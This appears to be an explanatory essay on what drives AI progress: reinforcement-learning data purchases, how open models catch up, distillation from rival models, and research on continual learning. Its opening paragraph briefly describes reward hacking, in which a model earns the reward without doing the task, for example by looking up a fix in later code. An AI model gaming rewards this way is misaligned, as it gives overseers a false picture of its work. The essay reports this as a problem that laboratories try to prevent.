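Some of the money also goes toward preventing reward hacking rather than teaching the model. In reward hacking, a model earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might look up the fix in a later version of the code. The people Barber and Denain interviewed were most concerned about this problem. Preventing it takes many rounds of revision, and a more efficient learner might find the same loopholes faster.

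Laboratories also buy data to raise their test scores. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, wrote in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that they pay thousands to millions of dollars for data that look practically identical to popular benchmarks.

The way laboratories choose tasks is better evidence for Patel's view. Reinforcement learning compares a model's successful and failed attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A laboratory therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks at the right difficulty, while a stuck student can often learn from a single explanation. Laboratories can partly make up for this by training models on worked solutions, but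 experts or other models have to write those solutions.

### Why open models catch up quickly

Anyone can download the weights of an open model. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

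The lag is longer on some narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results showing a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly. Lambert also thinks that Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are.

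Patel infers from how quickly rivals catch up that data drive most progress. He argues that rivals can train on a model's answers but can't see its settings, training tricks or small design changes. If those mattered most, catching up should take longer.

The argument assumes that methods are hard to copy, but this hasn't been true of some important ones. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months. Knowing that a method works can persuade rivals to put in the effort needed to rediscover it. Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them.

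Still, some methods probably stay private, since the MIT study of 809 models found lasting differences between developers. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for having a tenth of the compute. Staff move both ways between richer and poorer laboratories, and the richer ones can use everything the poorer ones publish.

Training costs fall over time, which also helps latecomers. Epoch AI's data allow a rough comparison:

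| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, it would have fallen about threefold in that time. Something else has to explain the remaining fourfold difference, approximately, unless the estimate of GPT-5's training compute is wrong.

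Training on other models' answers could account for the unexplained factor. Epoch AI thinks this reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, though it calls the evidence patchy. Ho's 10-fold rate may already include some of that reduction, in which case the unexplained factor would be larger.

Kimi K2.5 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. More compute in its own training can't explain that, but the compute that other companies used to build their models may have contributed through its training data.

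### How much distillation contributes

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had about 20 billion tokens, so that much data could meaningfully improve a model.

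His assumptions imply that DeepSeek's share was between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens. He considers this share negligible, but Epoch AI notes that developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's exchanges may still have mattered little, because it used some of them to have Claude grade answers or rewrite replies on politically sensitive subjects.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer a great deal of skill. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME problems. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The smallest model came much closer to R1 on an easier mathematics test, scoring 83.9% compared with R1's 97.3%, so a single benchmark can overstate or understate how well distillation works.

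Lambert doubts that distillation explains everything, mainly because reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts. An attempt copied from another model may contain steps that the model being trained would almost never take, so it doesn't show which of that model's existing behaviors to strengthen. Generating attempts also uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and a company can't avoid this by copying.

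Millidge agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He says copied reasoning mostly gives a model enough early success for reinforcement learning to begin, and the large gains come afterwards. DeepSeek showed that this start isn't essential by training a version of R1 directly from a pretrained model, although the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. Millidge also says Western laboratories do something similar to distillation when they pay human experts to write down their reasoning, and he thinks Chinese companies copy from models mainly because it is cheaper.

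In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning contributes more of the final performance. He still expects it to help when a company enters a new field, such as advanced physics. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been used as a teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

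These points weaken Patel's inference more than his general view. He counts reinforcement learning as a way to generate data, so data could still drive most of the progress. But a lab trying to catch up can't copy that data from a rival model's answers. It has to build or buy environments, check that the grading works and run the training, which requires methods and compute as well as data.

Rival laboratories train on some of the same environments. Barber and Denain found that suppliers charge four to five times as much for an exclusive deal, so a laboratory can save money by agreeing to a non-exclusive one and having its competitors train on the same tasks. This sharing would help laboratories that are behind catch up without copying any model's answers.

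Another possible explanation for the fairly steady lag is that followers' share of compute hasn't changed much, though Epoch AI offers this only as a weak guess. A steady lag is also consistent with copied data or copied methods, so the lag alone doesn't show which of the three matters most.

### How products learn from their users

Products can store what users tell them without changing a model's weights. ChatGPT's memory feature, as OpenAI described it in 2025, stores notes about the user, draws on earlier conversations and adds relevant material to the model's input. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, loads a file of instructions at the start of a session. Developers may also use conversations to train later models, depending on users' settings, but anything learned this way is available only once a new model is released.

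The company behind Cursor, a programming tool, came closer to continual learning in 2025. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. The company repeatedly released a new version, recorded which suggestions people accepted, and trained the next version on those records within hours. It reported that one such version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This training changed the model's weights, but everyone got the same model rather than a copy that learned separately from their own use.

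Companies avoid updating weights during use for safety and cost reasons as well as technical ones. Lambert wrote in 2025 that nobody had worked out how to add new abilities to a model in production, but that it was probably feasible. He expected release and control to be harder, because a model that changes constantly leaves no time for the usual safety training. Separate weights for every user would also be expensive to store and run, though small sets of extra weights would reduce the cost. That most products lack such updates is therefore weak evidence for the ceiling claim.

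### Whether continual learning is the missing part

Patel made his case for continual learning in 2025, a year before his essay on data. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes much of it. Patel had tried using language models for simple writing and editing tasks for his podcast and rated them 5 out of 10. He complained that they didn't improve with practice as an employee would.

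He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written advice. He argued that no set of instructions would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Mowshowitz replied that a user can supply far more than a page of advice. The input can hold many worked examples, and the model can write programs that preserve what it has learned. Patel had noticed that a model began to match his style after he rewrote a few paragraphs, but lost that ability when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggested saving the rewritten paragraphs and starting the next session with them.

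Both had seen Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement after it summarised a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz proposed writing the reason into the code. That works for a fact someone knows to record, but a skill that nobody can put into words is harder to save.

Sutton argued in his interview with Patel that agents should keep learning because the world is too large to teach them everything in advance. Each job, he said, involves particular people and circumstances. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He imagined a future system that would start out like a very able teenager and learn its job after release. In his view, the system would have to learn more from each experience, not just store more experience.

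Amodei disagreed that the lack of continual learning must be a barrier. He told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning from long inputs might be enough to produce most of the economic value people expect from AI, though Anthropic was also working on continual learning. He compared a million tokens of input to days or weeks of human reading.

Patel's own figure of 2,000 words an hour gives a similar result. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a million tokens would take 375 hours, or roughly nine working weeks. An agent that records every file it opens would reach a million tokens much sooner. Long inputs could therefore replace an employee's first weeks of experience, but replacing years of it would require much longer inputs or good notes.

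Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the difference between how models and humans learn is one of degree. He thinks people mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but he thinks they are improving at both. He thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably work for Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't made this easy to use.

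Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028. His scenario begins with crude methods, such as fine-tuning a model on records of its work every week and later every day. He thinks AI systems that do AI research will find better methods sooner than Patel expects.

### Experiments with models that update themselves

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested one method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). A model with 7 billion parameters reads a passage, writes its own study notes and fine-tunes itself on them. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write useful training data.

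Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, barely more than without training. Adding the model's own notes raised the score to 47.0%, slightly higher than adding notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when the model studied a series of passages, each update damaged some of what it had learned from earlier passages. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is the main difference between changing the weights once and continual learning.

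In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google tried to design a network that forgets less. Different parts of their Hope model update at different speeds, so some can follow the current input while others preserve older knowledge. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer of similar size and had a higher average score on common-sense questions. Those tests measure language ability after ordinary training. A test closer to an employee's experience would give the model months of changing work and check whether it still remembered what it learned in the first week.
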